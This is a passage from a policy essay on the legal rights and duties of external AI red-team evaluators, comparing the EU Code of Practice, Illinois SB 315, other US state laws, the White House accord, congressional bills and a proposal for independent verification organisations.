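Evaluators' weak bargaining power is harder to deal with. An evaluator of the most advanced models has only a handful of possible hosts, while a penetration-testing company that loses one client can look for others among thousands of businesses. The developer of a hosted model can also close a researcher's account, whereas a software researcher can often buy a copy of the product and test it without the maker's help. Individual hosts have put pressure on security researchers too, as DJI did in 2017, but those researchers could move on to other companies' products.

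The evidence that evaluators' weak bargaining power holds back their agreements with AI developers is indirect. In June 2026 METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and four months later it won the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. The comparison is rough because the companies differ. But the field didn't mature much in those four months, while developers came under heavy public pressure. METR also had donors, which made it easier to refuse bad terms. A shared fund for evaluators would give smaller organisations a similar advantage.

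Short test periods limit what evaluators can find, but they only partly explain why rules are missing. A bank can have a full set of rules for a three-week test because it settles them beforehand. Lack of time is an obstacle when the parties have to write the rules from scratch for each test, particularly with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours like Irregular's. A developer could avoid this by signing standing terms with each evaluator and adding only the model version, scope and dates for each new test.

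Cybersecurity has faced legal pressure that AI red-teaming has mostly lacked. Penetration testers insist on a signed document because they could face criminal charges without one. Someone who only tries jailbreaks runs little risk of charges, so she can start work with just an account, and neither side has to discuss what it owes the other. Anti-hacking law also doesn't force a reluctant host to accept a red team, so financial regulators ordered selected firms to undergo tests. An AI developer can still turn outside testers away unless a law requires it to let them in.

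## Which of these duties does the law make binding?

As of November 2026, the law makes very few of these duties binding. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan and doesn't have to attack a model. The European Union comes closer to protecting red teams, but only through a code of practice that developers can decline to sign. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the new US state laws gives an outside evaluator a right to publish its findings.

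### What signatories of the EU code owe evaluators

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them adversarially and reduce "systemic" risks, those serious enough to affect the whole EU market or public safety. The duty to have outsiders do the testing comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), not from the Act. The chapter always counts four risks as systemic: mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

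Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a new model, in addition to its own staff. It must give the outsiders adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk, these can include access to the model's internal computations and to the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as past test results and enough computing power to repeat a run. The signatory may not store or analyse test prompts and answers without the evaluators' express permission. The published excerpts from OpenAI's contract don't settle whether OpenAI may do this without permission.

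In return, the evaluators must have relevant expertise, keep their own systems secure and agree to protect confidential information. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaching conclusions free from its control. METR seems to meet this definition, but Faculty, which Anthropic pays, may not.

A signatory can skip outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. This requires that, for the risk in question, the company foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company knows of no change that would materially raise the risk. The company makes this judgement itself but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that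 supervises these models.

The second is when the company has searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It may then go ahead as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. A company could easily meet this condition by offering terms bad enough to put off qualified evaluators, although it would have to explain the outcome to the AI Office.

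After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing applicants. They also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This combines the two safe harbours that researchers asked developers for in 2024. To keep the protection, evaluators must:

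- not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- not deliberately access user data unlawfully, and collect as little as possible if they come across it;
- not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- not use findings as threats;
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless there is an exceptional reason, such as a finding that would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days usual in software.

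To get this protection, Ines, the fictional researcher from Ohio, would have to apply and be accepted, not just open an account, and her work would have to concern a systemic risk. In countries such as Belgium, defences under anti-hacking law might help her without an application, but they don't oblige a developer to give her access. Under the Code, the promise not to retaliate covers only tests after release. An evaluator who tests a model before release, and hopes the developer will invite it back, gets no equivalent promise.

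### Can anyone enforce the code?

Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters to evaluators. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It must still obey the AI Act, but it hasn't made the Code's promises to evaluators.

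Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarn, the fictional developer, had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million.

However, these powers enforce the AI Act, not the Code. If Tarn signed the Code and then refused to give outside evaluators access, it would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office might investigate. But the Code gives a rejected evaluator no claim of its own, so the evaluator could only report the refusal to the AI Office and hope that it acts.

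The AI Office sees far more than the public. Signatories must send it a report on each model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report covers what access outside evaluators had and why the company chose them. The evaluators can also tell the Office directly what access they had, which would make it harder for a company to exaggerate. The company must include any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so an agreement like the one METR signed with OpenAI in June 2026 could still keep findings out of public view.

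Bystanders get less protection. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The report must identify the victim, but the Code doesn't require the company to warn the victim.

### What Illinois, California and New York require

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The audit requirement applies from 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

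The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

An audit of this kind may reveal little about red-teaming. Illinois requires each developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. In the existing frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for work with third parties "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken either commitment.

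In the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, a version from before final passage, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. If the final Act kept that wording, a developer can share an early model with a red team without triggering the duties that come with a release, so it can't use those duties as an excuse for keeping evaluators out.

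According to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must also keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation, at most a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company, and up to $3 million for each later one.

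At most, the state laws protect employees from retaliation. Illinois requires developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to staff who use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's 2025 frontier AI law lets covered employees sue over retaliation, but it protects only reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, so a conversation with an outside evaluator like METR would not be covered. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions and requires no audit, so it gives evaluators neither access nor protection.

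In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI evaluators, both described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). SB 813 lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. To be designated, an organisation must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to undergo an evaluation, so a designated IVO still needs a developer's invitation to evaluate its system.

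Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs. Participation is voluntary, and a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This could encourage more companies to take part, but it also gives them a reason to want a favourable result.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congress hasn't passed it, so breaking it carries no penalty, and an evaluator shut out by a company could not sue under it. A company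 that falsely told customers it was keeping the accord might face a claim for deceiving them, but that wouldn't give the evaluator access.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would go much further. Large developers would have to undergo an assessment every six months, in which IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would verify that the developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Members of Congress introduced the bill in July 2026, and it had not become law by October, when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their list. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

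Another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was still a discussion draft in June. It would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. None of the enacted laws offers evaluators as much legal protection. If the immunity covered accidents during tests, a bystander might be unable to sue an evaluator that carelessly damaged their systems. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

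Anthropic has put its own draft to Congress. Under that draft, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The known harm from the 2026 break-ins was far smaller.

### Who should accredit, pay and choose?

Most of these laws and bills leave the developer's influence over its evaluator largely intact. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to how banks bought credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing the work among separate bodies to avoid repeating this.

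An oversight body would decide which organisations to accredit as IVOs, and for which kinds of work. It could be a government agency or a nonprofit, but it couldn't carry out evaluations itself. It would inspect random, high-stakes and disputed cases, and could withdraw an IVO's accreditation for poor work.

**Payment.** Developers would pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a common fund. US drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their products. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. It would reserve part of the money for retests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

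IVOs would bid for each evaluation with a plan of what they would test and what access they needed, and an independent committee would choose among them. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

Under this scheme, an arbitrator could order Tarn to hand over its monitoring logs if it refused. If the logs didn't exist, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so Tarn couldn't pass by withholding information.

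The proposal is weaker on publication, because only the developer and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits, plus anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. METR can already publish more than that about Anthropic. Two of the paper's four authors also work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain business from compulsory evaluations, although their scheme would stop it from choosing its own clients.

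### The duties compared

In the table, a dash marks a term that the available descriptions don't settle.

| Rule | Access | Independence | Protection from retaliation | Right to publish | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release (voluntary) | Adequate access, information and time | No dependence on the developer, which chooses the evaluator | None stated | Depends on the contract | AI Office, through the AI Act |
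| EU code, after release (voluntary) | Free, for accepted applicants | Same definition; published selection criteria | Legal and technical | Yes, normally after at most 30 business days | AI Office, through the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 (binding; audits from 2028) | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No financial interest in the developer, which hires the auditor | Employees only | None for the auditor; a redacted report comes out | Illinois attorney general |
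| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | None | A condition of designation under SB 813 | — | — | Government Operations Agency |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | None | None | None | None | New York attorney general |
| White House accord (voluntary) | — | — | — | — | Nobody |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Assessment every six months | Licensed assessors | — | — | Department of Commerce would license assessors |
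| Kalkar and colleagues (proposal) | Whatever the approved plan needs | A common fund chooses and pays | Pay can't depend on the findings | Short public statement; full report confidential | Oversight body and arbitrator |

### Is it too early for mandatory rules?

A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants. The October 2026 dispute over editorial control showed how quickly such a promise can come into question, and an evaluator less well known than METR might not have got better terms. A law would also stop a developer from gaining an advantage by allowing less scrutiny than its rivals. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's audits as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Financial regulators already go further by ordering tests of banks and reading the repair plans.

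Evaluations cost money, take staff away from other work and can delay a release. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between models at leading developers, and a full 20-day evaluation of every model would take up nearly half of that. An annual audit would be cheaper, but about six models could come out between audits. The EU code's exemption for models that are no riskier than their predecessors is a reasonable compromise, provided the AI Office checks how companies use it. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts to make each evaluation easier to negotiate. Expense is a weak objection for the largest developers, but a small company with one capable model has a better case for lower fees or outside help.

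Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. If several laws required evaluations at once, some developers might end up with inexperienced evaluators or former colleagues. This shortage is a reason to phase the duties in, as Illinois has done by waiting until 2028. It is a weaker reason to delay legislation altogether, because few people will train as evaluators if developers don't have to buy evaluations.

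More evaluators wouldn't necessarily mean more independent ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by the international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Among the 12 projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, money or model access it required never achieved more than partial independence. A law that only requires a developer to involve outsiders could also leave those outsiders no more than partly independent.

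**Secrecy.** Compulsory access would spread trade secrets and dangerous details to more people. Illinois makes auditors follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, which protects the secrets but lets the developer write the rules. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body vet evaluators' security, restrict copying and withdraw the status of any IVO that mishandled information. They concede that nobody has tested how much protection is enough. Developers already share many of these secrets with evaluators they trust, so legislators mainly need to settle who decides when an evaluator has asked for too much.

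The most serious objection is that standards would be premature. If nobody has shown that a test measures what it is meant to, a law requiring developers to pass it could reward them for doing well on a poor test, and a certificate could falsely reassure the public. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists, and requirements to expand only as methods improve.

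That is a good reason not to write pass marks into law yet, but it doesn't apply to rules about how hosts and red teams treat each other. A ban on retaliation against evaluators would work even if the science of evaluation were still poor, and so would a duty to warn a server's owner that a model had broken into it.
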